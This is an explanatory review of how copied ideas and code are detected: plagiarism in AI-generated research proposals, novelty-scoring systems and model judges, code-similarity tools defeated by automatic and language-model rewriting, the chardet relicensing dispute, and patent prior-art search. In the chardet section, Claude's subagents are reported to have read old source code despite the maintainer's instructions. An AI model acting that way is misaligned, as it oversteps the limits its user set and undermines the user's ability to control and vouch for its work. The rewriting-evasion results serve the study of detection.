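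The reviewers' main objection was that the experts saw no human-written papers. An expert who presumes copying and searches for an hour might also find substantial overlap in many ordinary papers. Gupta and Pruthi responded with a quick substitute, using a language model to extract accusations of copying from the peer reviews of 990 human-written papers. The rate of accusations ranged from 0.8% to 6.3% across the four conferences. These low rates could partly reflect different instructions, because those reviewers had not been told to look for copying, and Gupta and Pruthi themselves argue that experts miss it without that instruction. One reviewer of Gupta and Pruthi's paper asked for substantial revision, while another suggested an award. The paper later won an Outstanding Paper award at ACL 2025.

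Even at the lower figure, the built-in check would have missed most copies. It discarded 1% of the proposals, so if 24% of those that passed were copies, it caught at most one copy in 25. If 15% were copies, it caught at most one in 16. Some of these misses are unsurprising, since a check that compares an idea with one paper at a time may pass a proposal that combines ideas from three.

### Search errors and comparison errors

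To find out which step fails, Gupta and Pruthi had a system based on GPT-4o write 480 proposals, each a deliberate rewrite of a single known paper. They gave the proposals to two language models, one from OpenAI's GPT-4 series and one from Anthropic's Claude series. The models recognised the copying in 88.8% and 89.0% of cases when they also received the source paper, and in 51.3% and 68.5% when they had to find it through a literature search.

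Because the losses at the two steps multiply, the search's share can be worked out. If recognition is as good after a search as it was with the source supplied, the share of sources that the search found is

0.513 / 0.888 ≈ 0.58 and 0.685 / 0.890 ≈ 0.77

By this estimate, one model's search missed about 42 of every 100 sources, and its comparison missed another six or seven. The other model's search missed 23, and its comparison missed another eight or nine. Both models used the same literature service, so the difference in the share of sources their searches found (58% and 77%) probably comes from the queries they wrote.

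The assumption may be too generous, because a source is probably harder to recognise among a list of similar papers than on its own. If recognition fell to 80%, the search would have found 64% of the sources for the weaker model and 86% for the better one. The search would still miss more sources than the comparison for the weaker model, but the comparison would miss slightly more for the better one. The search must have found at least 51% and 69%, unless a model identified some papers from its training data. Gupta and Pruthi conclude that finding the source is the bottleneck, which is likely but less certain for the better model. All 480 proposals were copies, so the test can't measure a false-alarm rate.

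Existing products did much worse. Like Turnitin, OpenScholar, which searches scientific papers and writes answers based on them, did not identify the source of any of the 36 proposals that Gupta and Pruthi gave it. Its true detection rate is therefore probably below 8%. OpenScholar was built to answer questions, not to detect copying, but it does search by meaning and still did not find the sources.

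The models tested were from 2024. Current models are much more capable and can search over many rounds, so they would probably do better, but no one seems to have published a repeat of the test with them.

Nobody seems to have fully replicated the expert study either. *Evaluating Novelty in AI-Generated Research Plans Using Multi-Workflow LLM Pipelines* (2026) cites it as a reason to check AI-generated claims carefully, but models its own expert evaluation on the earlier novelty ratings by Si and colleagues. The team behind the AI Scientist replied in *Nature* that many of the uncited overlaps were omissions of a kind common among human authors. Without a control group, nobody can say how common such omissions are. The reply is fair about blame, but it doesn't help anyone who relies on the check to find out whether an idea is new.

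*AgentRxiv* (2025), which describes a system for sharing papers between AI research agents, addresses the 24% finding. Its developers ran the abstracts of their best AI-written papers through three plagiarism detectors, which flagged nothing. They called this a first-pass measure, and it is a weak one, because such detectors tend to miss rewritten ideas. They got a more useful result by asking OpenAI's Deep Research, an agent that searches the web, for the most closely related work. It found an earlier prompting method related to one of their own.

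### Testing a check without deciding what is novel

Expert studies are slow, and experts disagree about novelty. Liu and Zhai test novelty checks without asking anyone whether a paper is novel. They keep the paper the same, change which earlier papers it is compared with, and see whether the novelty score moves in the right direction.

They set out three rules, which they call axioms. Under the redundancy axiom, the score must fall when the collection covers more of the paper's content. The relevance axiom requires it to rise when the collection becomes less relevant, for example when papers from another field replace those on the paper's own topic. The temporality axiom requires it to fall as the collection moves later in time, because later work is more likely to contain the same ideas. If s(P, C) is the novelty score of paper P against collection C, the simplest redundancy test is

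s(P, C ∪ {P}) < s(P, C)

In words, adding an exact copy of the paper to the collection must lower its score.

Liu and Zhai ran these tests on ten AI research topics, with 100 papers per topic and 1,165 to 1,862 papers in each topic's collection. They evaluated ten systems, four of which use embeddings. Yin and colleagues' metric is the distance from a paper to its nearest neighbour in the collection. RND, short for relative neighbourhood density, measures how crowded the area around the paper is. SemNovel reduces the embeddings to two dimensions before measuring distances, and FastTextLOF detects unusual titles.

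NovaScore uses a language model to split a paper into claims and checks whether the collection already contains each one. ARC, the check in AutoResearchClaw, compares keywords and titles. The AI Scientist has a language model read the retrieved papers and judge the idea, while RAG-Novelty gives the model only summary figures about them. OpenNovelty and the tournament that Si and colleagues used to rank ideas produce no scores, so Liu and Zhai tested them separately from the other four.

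The table gives the share of papers for which each score moved in the right direction. A score that did not move counts as a failure. A score that moved at random would get about 0.5.

| System | Exact copy added | Paraphrased copy added | A quarter of the claims added, spread out | All claims added to one paper | Papers from a distant field instead | Cited papers removed | Later papers instead of recent ones |
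|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yin | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.66 | 0.79 | 1.00 | 0.59 | 0.42 |
| RND | 0.99 | 0.97 | 0.53 | 0.60 | 0.99 | 0.79 | 0.36 |
| SemNovel | 0.43 | 0.40 | 0.51 | 0.46 | 0.05 | 0.43 | 0.54 |
| FastTextLOF | 0.52 | 0.50 | – | – | 0.65 | 0.45 | 0.50 |
| NovaScore | 0.73 | 0.49 | 0.43 | 0.51 | 0.46 | 0.38 | 0.31 |
| AI Scientist | 0.70 | 0.73 | 0.50 | 0.59 | 0.89 | 0.64 | 0.40 |
| RAG-Novelty | 0.28 | 0.26 | 0.24 | 0.23 | 0.29 | 0.23 | 0.17 |
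| ARC | 1.00 | 0.60 | 0.02 | 0.12 | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.02 |

The two simplest embedding metrics, Yin and RND, detected nearly every paraphrased copy but did much worse when the content was spread across several papers. To test this, Liu and Zhai had a model extract and reword about seven claims from each paper's title and abstract, then added the claims one by one to the abstracts of similar papers. With a quarter of the claims added, Yin's score fell for 66% of papers and RND's for 53%, and most of the remaining scores did not change. Even with every claim added, Yin's average distance fell only from 0.230 to 0.206. A research proposal that borrows from several papers poses the same difficulty.

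No system reliably gave a paper a lower score against later papers than against the most recent earlier ones. Some of the other low figures have technical causes. For example, SemNovel recalculates its two-dimensional map for every collection. With a fixed map, it passed the distant-field test for 99% to 100% of papers.

### A judge that missed an exact copy

When an exact copy of a paper was added to the collection, RAG-Novelty lowered its score for only 28% of papers, left it the same for 53%, and raised it for 19%. The system searches for the ten most similar papers but gives the language model only their average similarity and average date, along with the title and abstract of the paper being scored. An exact copy has a similarity of 1, so if it replaces a paper with a similarity of 0.7, the average rises by only 0.03. The prompt also labels higher similarity as "better", which is unlikely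 to help the model penalize copies.

RAG-Novelty, however, looked like the best of the eight scoring systems when judged by agreement with human reviewers. Liu and Zhai compared the systems' scores with the novelty ratings that reviewers gave papers at ICLR, a large machine-learning conference. RAG-Novelty's scores had a rank correlation of 0.69 with the ratings of technical novelty, and no other system exceeded 0.18. The correlation barely changed, to 0.68, when Liu and Zhai gave RAG-Novelty the search results of a randomly chosen other paper, and it disappeared when they considered only accepted papers. RAG-Novelty was apparently scoring a paper's overall quality from its title and abstract, and reviewers tend to rate good papers as novel. A developer who compared the eight systems only against human ratings would therefore have chosen one that ignores earlier work.

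The AI Scientist's judge does read the retrieved papers, and it responded more sensibly. But in 30% of cases, its estimated probability that a paper was novel rose after a copy of that paper was added to the collection. Liu and Zhai needed access to the model's probabilities, so they ran the judge with GPT-4o mini, a small, older model. A current model might do better.

Si and colleagues rank ideas in a tournament, comparing them in pairs and asking a model which one a top conference accepted. Among code-generation papers, a paper dropped in rank 71% of the time when a copy of it entered the tournament and 73% of the time when an unrelated paper did. The ranking therefore does not catch copied ideas that have passed the literature check.

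OpenNovelty did best. It extracts a paper's claimed contributions, searches for each one, and must cite evidence when it concludes that earlier work already contains it. In tests on 50 papers from each of two topics, it traced every exact copy and 96% to 100% of the paraphrases to the added paper. It identified the added material in 76% to 78% of cases where the claims were spread out. It raised no false alarms on 99 unaltered collections, which suggests a false-alarm rate below about 3%. It used about half a million tokens per paper, so checking thousands of ideas would be expensive. Liu and Zhai restricted its search to the small collections, so its results on the open literature could be considerably worse.

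### Why embeddings did well here and poorly in open search

Yin's metric found 99% of the paraphrased copies, while OpenScholar found none of the 36 rewritten proposals. The tests differ in several ways, all of which favour the embeddings in the benchmark.

First, the collections are small. The paraphrases had an average cosine similarity of 0.90 to the original papers. If Yin's distance is 1 minus the cosine similarity, as is usual, the nearest other paper had a similarity of about 0.77. The paraphrase therefore became the nearest neighbour almost every time. In a larger corpus, some unrelated paper is more likely to come closer than the copy. If a random paper has a one in 100,000 chance of doing so, a collection of 1,500 papers would almost never contain one, but a corpus of 50 million would contain about 500. A check that reads the first ten or twenty results might then never reach the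 source.

The benchmark also doesn't need a threshold. It only tests whether each paper's score is lower than the same paper's score without the copy, so even a tiny drop counts. In real use, a check runs once against the existing literature, and there is no score with the source removed to compare against. The check has to distinguish a copy from an idea on a popular topic using only a distance of, say, 0.15.

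The copies were also easy to detect. Each paraphrased a whole title and abstract, kept the same claims and often the same technical names, and shared more than half of its individual words with the original. A research proposal that reuses a method for a different purpose may have a very different abstract.

Liu and Zhai have evidence that real cases are harder even in small collections. They searched ICLR peer reviews for comments that disputed a paper's novelty by naming an earlier one, and found 197 pairs of papers. When they added the earlier paper to the collection, Yin's score fell for only 25% of papers and RND's for 34%. NovaScore moved in the right direction as often as in the wrong one (47 times each), which is no better than chance.

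Yin's metric fails here because it uses only the nearest paper, and the paper the reviewer named was typically the eighth nearest. A check of the nearest 20 would have included it in more than half the cases. But in a collection ten times as large with the same mix of papers, about 70 others would typically be closer, so checking the nearest 20 would no longer be enough. These reviewers also tended to name well-known papers, which are presumably easier to find than obscure ones.

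Newer systems combine word search with embeddings, which should help. *NoveltyScope* (Tian and Liang, 2026) describes one that searches with both BM25 and embeddings, merges the rankings, and checks that any passage it quotes appears in the source. It searches separately for the paper's general problem and for up to two of its claimed contributions, and it describes the contributions in general technical terms instead of the paper's own names. That should help with cases like the resonance graph. But its index contains only titles and abstracts, and as Tian and Liang point out, the search can miss an overlap that appears only in a methods section. Like any literature search, it also can't find unpublished work.

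Tian and Liang tested the system's scoring on 50 papers with known novelty ratings, ten for each value from 1 to 5. In the best configuration, the scores were off by 1.16 points on average. Giving every paper a 3 would have produced an average error of 1.20. The other four configurations did worse than this baseline, with errors between 1.22 and 1.68. The test gives little reason to trust the final score, although the ratings came from a different task and the test does not measure how well the system finds sources. The quoted passages are probably more useful, since a reader can check them.

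### Models that overrate novelty

When a search returns nothing relevant, the verdict depends largely on the model's own idea of what is novel, and models tend to be generous. Yan, Li and Feng (2025), in *NoveltyRank*, asked GPT-5.1 whether each of 10,889 recent papers was novel. They counted papers accepted at top conferences as novel and randomly chosen papers from arXiv as not novel. The model called 98.6% of the accepted papers novel, but only 12% of the papers that it called novel were accepted ones. That is about what it would get by answering "novel" every time, since accepted papers made up 12.5% of the set. (The published figures don't quite fit together. Going by the reported accuracy, the model called about 88% of all the papers novel.)

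Conference acceptance is a poor measure of novelty, and many of the randomly chosen papers surely contained something new. So the model was wrong less often than it appears from these numbers. But a check that passes around nine in ten papers doesn't filter out much, whatever share of them should pass.

In a more careful study, *On the Limits of LLM-as-Judge for Scientific Novelty Assessment*, Sinhahajari, Majumder and Poria (2026) compared model judges with people. They collected 1,434 research questions from 746 recent computer-science papers, then gave language models the earlier work that had inspired each paper and asked for five research questions. Two judges, Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek V4 Pro, scored the generated and published questions for originality, non-obviousness and how well they addressed a gap in the literature.

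When the judges scored each question separately, both rated GPT-5.5's best question as less obvious than the published one in 27.2% of cases, and most of the rest were ties. When they saw the questions side by side, the figure rose to 49.1%. Both methods favour the models because they compare the best of five attempts with a single published question, so this advantage cannot explain the increase.

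Two human experts then compared GPT-5.5's best question with the published one in 50 cases, without knowing which was which.

| Evaluator | Generated question less obvious | Published question less obvious | Tie |
|---|---|---|---|
| First expert | 14% | 78% | 8% |
| Second expert | 38% | 56% | 6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 82% | 8% | 10% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 52% | 18% | 30% |

The experts agreed with each other in 60% of cases, so the human verdict is not very stable either. They agreed with the model judges in 22% to 40% of cases. If Sinhahajari and colleagues used the judges' scores to pick the best of the five questions, the selection exaggerated the judges' preference for it. Even so, both experts preferred the published questions, while both models preferred the generated ones.

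The experts explained that many generated questions looked like research gaps but were narrow and stayed too close to the background papers. Under one embedding model, however, the published questions were closer to the background papers, with an average similarity of 0.61, compared with 0.55 to 0.60 for the generated ones. A check that treated distance from earlier work as novelty would therefore have made the same mistake as the model judges. The judges did better when asked about narrowness directly. On a scale from 0 to 3, with higher scores for questions more tied to a single source, Gemini gave the published questions an average of 0.47 and the generated ones between 1.00 and 1.55.

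This study measures whether a question is obvious, so it doesn't measure how often the generated questions were copies of existing ones. It matters for novelty checks because many automated research systems use a model judge to decide which ideas to pursue. If that judge scores ideas higher for being worded like a research gap than for identifying a real one, the system will select ideas worded that way, even before anyone trains a model on the score.

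Human raters can also overrate ideas they see only on paper. In *The Ideation-Execution Gap* (2025), a follow-up to the 2024 study, Si and colleagues had researchers carry out both AI-generated and human ideas. The AI-generated ideas turned out much worse than they had first looked.

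## Code similarity tools and rewritten programs

Students were disguising copied programs long before language models existed, because anyone can rename every variable in a program within minutes. The tools programming teachers use to detect copying therefore ignore names. The two most common are Moss, a free web service, and JPlag, an open-source program.

### Tokens and shared runs

Both tools first reduce a program to tokens, which here stand for kinds of program element, such as the start of a loop or an assignment. Maisch, Schmid and colleagues (2025), in *Same Same But Different*, illustrate this with a Java function that has five lines, not counting the closing brackets:

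```
printRoots(int n) {
  for (int i = 0; i < n; i++) {
    double d = sqrt(i);
    d++;
    println(d);
  }
}
```

The table shows its tokens before and after two kinds of change.

| Version | Tokens |
|---|---|
| Original | method start, variable, loop start, variable, assign, variable, call, assign, call, loop end, method end |
| Every variable renamed | the same |
| "For" loop turned into a "while" loop, last two lines merged | method start, variable, variable, loop start, variable, call, call, assign, assign, loop end, method end |

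Renaming has no effect because the tokens contain no names. The restructured version prints the same numbers, but the longest run of tokens it shares with the original is "variable, loop start, variable".

JPlag looks for runs of tokens that occur in both programs, ignores those below a minimum length, and reports the share of tokens that the remaining runs cover. The restructured function would score 3/11, or 27%, with a minimum of three tokens, and 0 with a minimum of four. (Maisch and colleagues give 0 for a minimum of three, apparently overlooking the three-token run.) Real minimums are longer because short runs turn up in almost every program. JPlag's default for Python is 12 tokens, more than this whole function contains.

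Moss compares samples of fingerprints, as Broder's method does. Its selection rule, called winnowing, never misses a long match, which Broder's random sampling can do by chance. As Devore-McDonald and Berger (2020) explain in *Mossad*, Moss hashes every run of k tokens, slides a window over t − k + 1 successive hashes, and keeps the smallest hash in each window. Two programs that share a run of t tokens share every hash in one window, including the smallest, so Moss always finds shared runs of at least t tokens. It can't find shared runs shorter than k tokens.

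Neither tool requires a matching run to be in the same place in both programs, so moving a whole function doesn't hide it. Changes inside a function make copying harder to detect because they cut long runs into pieces below the minimum length.

### Early automatic rewriting

Programming teachers, like Gienapp and colleagues, had assumed that disguising copying well took more effort than it was worth. Devore-McDonald and Berger showed in 2020 that this was no longer true of programs. Their tool MOSSad, which borrows ideas from genetic programming, automatically rewrote student programs, usually within minutes, into working variants that scored below 25% in Moss. They also made 30 variants of each of five programs, and no two variants of the same program scored above 27% against each other. Thirty doctoral students who graded a mixture of student-written and rewritten programs found the two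 kinds about equally readable and reported nothing suspicious.

JPlag did no better, scoring pairs that included a rewritten program at 1.1% on average, compared with 28.2% for pairs of ordinary student programs. These averages cover all pairs, not just each copy and its source, but they show that the rewritten programs resembled the rest of the class less than honest work did. A teacher could in principle look for unusually low scores as well as high ones, although an honest student with an unusual solution would also score low.

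In *Fooling MOSS Detection with Pretrained Language Models*, Biderman and Raff (2022) had GPT-J, an early open language model, write programs from scratch instead of rewriting existing ones. They gave it seven introductory Java exercises, the easiest of which was to print a line five times. The solutions needed only light corrections by hand, and Moss didn't flag them. But tasks this small gave Moss little code to compare. Each exercise came with about 50 copies that people had disguised to different degrees, and the more thoroughly disguised ones scored about the same as independent solutions.

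### Two defences tested on four kinds of change

In *Evaluating Software Plagiarism Detection in the Age of AI*, Sağlam and Schmid (2025) ran the broadest test so far, with over four million comparisons in JPlag. They used six collections of real student programs. Two were small Java collections of 27 and 28 programs. Two larger ones, from a German university, contained 626 tic-tac-toe games and 434 board games averaging 1,529 lines. The other two contained 59 and 18 programs in C or C++.

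After removing the copies they knew of, Sağlam and Schmid created about 800 new programs in four ways. They inserted statements that do nothing, applied automatic refactoring (restructuring that preserves behaviour), asked GPT-4 to rewrite programs with 15 different prompts, and had GPT-4 write programs from the assignment text alone.

They tested two defences from their own earlier work. Token sequence normalisation works out which parts of a program depend on each other, removes statements that have no effect, and puts independent statements in a fixed order before the comparison. After the comparison, subsequence match merging joins neighbouring matches separated by only a small gap, so that an interrupted copy counts as one long match again.

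The table shows how far each defence separated copied programs from independent ones. Each figure is the median similarity between copies and their sources minus the median similarity between independent student programs, in percentage points. Ranges show the variation across collections. Programs that GPT-4 wrote from scratch have no source, so the last row compares them with each other.

| Kind of change | Collections | No defence | Normalisation | Merging | Both |
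|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inserted statements | 6 | −0.8 to 19.6 | 26.4 to 99.7 | 8.0 to 51.5 | 61.2 to 93.4 |
| Refactoring | 4 | 7.8 to 18.8 | 7.0 to 18.0 | 17.6 to 36.0 | 17.3 to 34.6 |
| GPT-4 rewriting | 5 | 9.9 to 66.7 | 6.8 to 69.4 | 10.3 to 77.8 | 7.5 to 76.3 |
| GPT-4 from scratch | 3 | 14.6 to 33.1 | 13.5 to 31.3 | 21.1 to 34.5 | 20.2 to 32.9 |

Inserting statements weakened plain JPlag's detection more than any other change but was the easiest to undo. In the tic-tac-toe collection, the altered copies had a median similarity of 5.3% to their sources, slightly less than the 6.1% between independent programs. Normalisation raised the copies' median to 99.5%. It worked less well on the C and C++ programs, where only both defences together produced a wide gap between copies and independent programs.

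Adding both defences to JPlag also raised MOSSad's median running time from 24 to 110 minutes on one collection and from 48 to 190 on the other. The typical program grew to more than four times its original length, which a grader would probably notice.

Normalisation did nothing against refactoring, as Sağlam and Schmid had expected, because refactored code contains few useless statements to remove. Merging roughly doubled the gap in three of the four collections.

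GPT-4's rewrites varied much more in their similarity to the sources. Without any defence, the median was 67% in one collection and 20% in another, and the assignment seemed to matter more than the wording of the request. The lowest-scoring copies are the hardest to find, and in the larger C++ collection a quarter of the rewrites scored below 9.7%, less than the typical score for two independent solutions. Some of these may not have been usable copies, since GPT-4 sometimes produced incomplete programs.

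Sağlam and Schmid concluded that GPT-4 disguised programs less reliably than the older algorithms. In over 50 attempts, GPT-4 failed to produce a valid rewrite of three programs of more than 300 lines. Their conclusion is probably out of date, because coding agents in 2026 rewrite whole projects.

The programs that GPT-4 wrote from scratch resembled each other more than student programs did. Among the tic-tac-toe games, the median similarity was 21% for generated pairs and 6% for human pairs. With both defences on, a teacher who read the 158 most similar pairs out of 220,780 would have seen 90% of the 50 generated programs. This method only works if several students use the same model, because a single generated program has no other generated program to match. Maisch and colleagues suggest that teachers add a few generated solutions to the comparison.

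Merging, one of the defences, also raised the median similarity of independent programs by 0.8 to 6.6 points. Sağlam and Schmid consider the effect on false alarms negligible, but they did not measure a false-alarm rate. They reject fixed thresholds because the normal range of scores differs between assignments, and they expect teachers to work down a ranked list instead. That's reasonable for a class, but it doesn't show how many pairs of independent programs a teacher would have to read.

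### Normalising the structure of a program

Normalisation helps because it can undo disguising changes without anyone first identifying them. If a tool turns every "for" loop into a "while" loop and replaces each single-use variable with the expression assigned to it, both versions of the five-line function end up with the same tokens.

Maisch and colleagues built Nocte, which does this for Java with 14 such rules. It represents each program as a graph of its structure and dependencies, applies the rules until nothing changes, and passes the resulting tokens to JPlag. On refactored copies, the gap between copied and independent programs rose to between 76 and 92 points. But the test favoured Nocte, because the copies contained only types of refactoring that its rules cover.

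Nocte made practically no difference on GPT-4's rewrites. GPT-4 had also changed algorithms and replaced code with calls to library functions, and none of Nocte's rules reversed those changes. Nocte also made independent programs look more alike. In the tic-tac-toe collection, it shifted the scores of independent pairs more, relative to their spread, than the scores of GPT-4's rewrites. More rules would catch more copies, but some would also remove real differences between students' solutions.

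Compiling a program is another form of normalisation, because it discards comments and layout and generally turns a "for" loop and the equivalent "while" loop into much the same instructions. Fedorov, Monden and colleagues (2026) used this to look for rewritten Java code in *Detection of LLM-assisted Code Plagiarism Using k-gram Software Birthmarks*. A software birthmark is a set of features that should remain when someone disguises a copied program, but differ between programs written independently. Their birthmark was the set of distinct sequences of k consecutive opcodes (the elementary instructions in a compiled Java file), with k from 1 to 6. An investigator can compute it even when the suspected copier has published only the compiled program.

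Fedorov and colleagues started with 19,277 source files from popular open-source projects, of which 1,812 compiled on their own. After removing very short and very long files, they had 352. Three models, ChatGPT-5.1-Codex-Mini, DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5, rewrote each file with instructions to change its syntax, format and structure but preserve its behavior. The researchers compared each rewrite with its original, and each original with files from unrelated projects.

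Each method's score was the harmonic mean of two rates, the share of copies it recognised and the share of unrelated files it cleared. Runs of two opcodes did best, averaging 0.83 over all the similarity measures, and runs of three did nearly as well. Single opcodes are too common to distinguish programs, while rewriting breaks up longer runs more easily. The best similarity measure was the Dice index, which counts the runs two files share. It averaged 0.95 when single opcodes were excluded. A measure that depends on the order of the runs averaged only 0.28, presumably because the models had moved so much code around. ChatGPT-5.1-Codex-Mini's rewrites were the hardest to detect.

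These figures are probably too optimistic. Fedorov and colleagues chose the best threshold for each method on the same files they tested it on. They also dropped the rewrites that didn't compile (10 from ChatGPT, 39 from DeepSeek and 54 from Claude). More importantly, all the negative examples came from unrelated projects. A file that parses dates is unlikely to resemble one that draws charts, so the test doesn't show whether birthmarks can distinguish a copy from a program written independently for the same purpose.

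Even a score of 0.95 might be too low for a large search. If the false positive and false negative rates were equal, the method would wrongly flag about 5% of unrelated files, or 5,000 out of 100,000.

### Behaviour does not prove copying

A perfect normaliser would reduce all programs that do the same thing to the same form. No such tool can exist for programs in general, because no procedure can decide for every pair of programs whether they behave alike. Even if one existed, it would be useless for detecting copied coursework, since it would flag every pair of correct solutions to an assignment.

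Testing what programs do also can't always distinguish copying from independent work. Matching results are evidence of copying only if they are more likely for copied programs than for independent ones. When an assignment fixes the inputs and outputs, every correct program passes the tests, whether or not it was copied. Sağlam and Schmid warn that a detector designed to match complete reimplementations could lead to false accusations against students who worked independently.

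Short pieces of code can be identical by coincidence. *On Plagiarism and Software Plagiarism* (Folea and Slusanschi, 2026) retells a story from Ken Thompson's 1984 Turing Award lecture. Thompson and Dennis Ritchie, the creators of Unix, once accidentally wrote the same 20-line assembly program, matching character for character.

Unusual choices that the task doesn't require are better evidence of copying. Normalisation removes many of these choices, so Nocte normalises only the representation that JPlag compares, and the teacher still sees the code as the students wrote it. Moss's maintainers likewise say that the case for plagiarism should stand on its own once someone has examined the code.

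### Checking rewrites of open-source code

In a class, the tool compares every submission with every other, and the source of a copied program is often among them. All the programs solve the same task, so some similarity is normal, and the teacher can see how much is usual for that assignment.

A company checking whether a program contains someone else's open-source code may have to search millions of files written for different purposes, so it needs to retrieve likely matches before comparing any of them closely. It may also have only the compiled program. Folea and Slusanschi add that commercial copiers can have far more money and motivation to hide a copy than students do.

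The best-known recent dispute concerned chardet, a Python library that detects a text's character encoding. It was simpler in one respect, because everyone knew which original to compare the new code with. *The relicensing of chardet* (Corbet, 2026) reports that the library had always carried the LGPL, a copyleft licence that requires anyone who distributes a modified version to keep the same terms. In March 2026 its maintainer, Dan Blanchard, released version 7.0.0 under the permissive MIT licence. Chardet's *Changelog* (2026) describes this version as a "ground-up" rewrite with the same public interface. Blanchard had produced it with Claude. Mark Pilgrim, the original author, objected that the old licence still applied.

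Blanchard answered with JPlag scores, which the software developer Simon Willison quoted on his blog. The new release had a maximum similarity of 1.29% with the previous one, while earlier releases had mostly scored between 80% and 93%. Blanchard said he started in an empty repository without access to the old code. In *chardet rewrite controversy*, a later account based on the session transcripts, he disclosed that Claude's subagents had read old source code in three sessions despite his instructions. He said they saw only the public interface or files that were mainly his own work. He also acknowledged that Claude's training data included chardet.

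In *A Low Similarity Score Does Not Show Independence after Source-Conditioned Repository Rewriting*, Moumoula, Nikiema and colleagues (2026) tested whether a low similarity score shows that a rewrite is independent of the original. They gave coding agents six copyleft Python projects to rewrite, with the original code open in the agent's workspace. They did not prompt the agents to hide a copy or evade a licence. In the main experiment, three agents each rewrote every project from the ground up three times, producing 54 rewrites.

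The median JPlag similarity to the original was 12.6%. Forty-two rewrites scored below 25%, and 34 of those also passed a fixed set of behaviour tests. The tests had only five or six cases per project and ran 20% to 58% of the original code, so a rewrite could pass without being complete. Rewrites of entirely different projects scored up to 10.5% against each other. Although the agent worked directly from the source, 22 of the 54 rewrites scored no higher than that against their own original, which made them indistinguishable from unrelated code by JPlag's measure.

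A smaller experiment on one project suggests that JPlag still detects rewritten programs when the changes are lighter. When agents were told to keep the file layout, the median similarity was 64%.

The scores were also erratic. Three runs of the same agent on the same project, with the same prompt, scored 48.2%, 2.2% and 38.7%. Differences between identical runs accounted for 61% of the variation, and the choice of agent accounted for almost none. In every combination of agent and project, the lowest of the three scores was 17.2% or less. Anyone shown a single low score therefore needs to know how many rewrites there were and how the published one was chosen.

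Unlike GPT-4's student programs, these rewrites could not be detected by their similarity to each other. The median similarity between two rewrites of the same project was only 8%.

Moumoula and colleagues then looked for traces that token matching ignores, such as imported libraries, unusual text strings and configuration values. None of these separated the rewrites from programs written independently for the same task. The rewrites kept 54% of the original's external imports, while unrelated projects shared only 10%. But when one of the researchers wrote a new program for each of the six projects from a specification, these programs also had 54% of the imports on average. A face-swapping tool, for example, needs certain image libraries no matter who writes it.

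That comparison is the weakest part of the study. All six programs came from one person who had read the originals, and Moumoula and colleagues extended them after seeing early results. With so few programs, they can't rule out that a useful trace exists. The result still casts doubt on tests such as Fedorov and colleagues', where the only negative examples are unrelated files.

None of this shows that chardet 7.0.0 is a disguised copy. Blanchard's process was different, and chardet owes more of its value to its own algorithms than most projects in the study do. The legal question is also narrower than whether the rewrite was independent. Richard Fontana, a co-author of the LGPL's third version, wrote in a comment quoted by Willison (2026) that he saw no basis so far for requiring the old licence, because nobody had identified copyrightable material from earlier versions in the new one. A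 low similarity score is somewhat relevant to that point, but it can't show whether the agent used the original.

For that, Moumoula and colleagues recommend keeping the prompts, logs and workspace contents. This extends clean-room engineering, in which one team writes a specification from the original program and another, which never sees the original code, builds the new one. Blanchard's transcripts, for example, showed contact with the old code that the 1.29% figure did not. But a session log can't show what a model learned in training. Moumoula and colleagues cite research in which code models reproduced the logic of their training code in different words, which overlap measures don't detect.

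The evidence on large-scale licence searches is more limited. Both 2026 studies compared each rewrite with a known original, so neither measured how often a search of a large open-source collection would find that original.

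## Patent prior-art search and reworded inventions

Patent law defines novelty more precisely than journals or conferences do. A patent application ends in claims, each a single sentence that defines the invention as a combination of features. A claim lacks novelty if one earlier document, or piece of prior art, discloses all of its features. If the features are spread over several documents, the claim counts as novel, but an examiner may still combine the documents and reject it as obvious. Most novelty checks on research papers did badly when features were spread over several documents.

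The rule concerns content, not wording. Ikoma and Mitamura (2025), in *Can AI Examine Novelty of Patents?*, quote the US examination manual, which requires a single document to contain every element of the claim, "either expressly or inherently described". Suppose someone applies for a patent with this invented claim:

> A watering device comprising a sensor that measures soil moisture, a valve that opens when the moisture falls below a set level, and a controller that keeps the valve closed if rain is forecast.

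An older patent for vineyards describes "an irrigation apparatus in which a probe gauges how wet the ground is, a gate admits flow once the reading drops under a limit, and a processor suppresses this when precipitation is expected". Another older patent, for gardens, has the same text as the new claim, except that the last part says "frost" instead of "rain".

| | Vineyard patent | Garden patent |
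|---|---|---|
| Moisture sensor | disclosed | disclosed |
| Valve that opens when the soil is dry | disclosed | disclosed |
| Valve stays closed if rain is forecast | disclosed | not disclosed |
| Trigram similarity to the claim | 0 | 0.83 |
| Claim is novel over this patent | no | yes |

The vineyard patent destroys the claim's novelty even though the two share no run of three words, while the garden patent leaves the novelty intact despite differing from the claim by only one word. Without the vineyard patent, an examiner could still argue that the claim was obvious by combining the garden patent with, for example, an article about sprinklers that check the rain forecast.

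An earlier document that describes a solenoid valve also discloses "a valve", but a mention of "a valve" usually doesn't disclose a solenoid valve. Replacing a specific term with a broader one therefore doesn't make an old invention new, although it may make the old document harder to find.

### How examiners search

To reject the watering claim, an examiner has to find the vineyard patent. Rewording affects some of the usual search methods more than others. Classification codes group patents by technical subject, so two watering devices should get similar codes whatever words their authors used. Keyword searches depend on the examiner thinking of the right synonyms, and *FullRecall* (2025), a paper on patent retrieval, cites inconsistent terminology as a persistent barrier. An examiner can follow citations from one relevant patent to others, but only after finding the first. Semantic search,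 which uses a trained model to look for similar content, can match "probe" with "sensor", but if it relies on embeddings, it shares their weaknesses.

Examiners at the US Patent and Trademark Office have had a semantic tool called Similarity Search since September 2022. A memo to examiners, *Advance Notice of Change to the MPEP* (Hanlon, 2025), made the tool mandatory for utility applications, which cover most inventions, and for plant applications. The tool builds its initial query from the applicant's wording in the application, but the examiner can then emphasise particular classification codes, paragraphs, sentences or words. The search can be run again after the applicant amends the text.

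Similarity Search returns only patent documents, so if a reworded invention comes from a research paper or a product manual, the tool can't find the source. Coverage of older and foreign patents is also uneven. Hanlon's memo lists full text for US patents granted since 1970 and scanned text back to 1920. For foreign documents, it lists images and, for many published since 1978, English abstracts. A feature that appears only in the body of a foreign patent may therefore be hard to find with a text search.

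The USPTO also piloted an automated search before examination, which gave applicants up to ten documents ranked by estimated relevance. According to the USPTO, the search models were trained on public patent texts, classifications, citations and human ratings of similarity. The citations should help the models find reworded inventions, because they often link documents that describe similar things in different terms.

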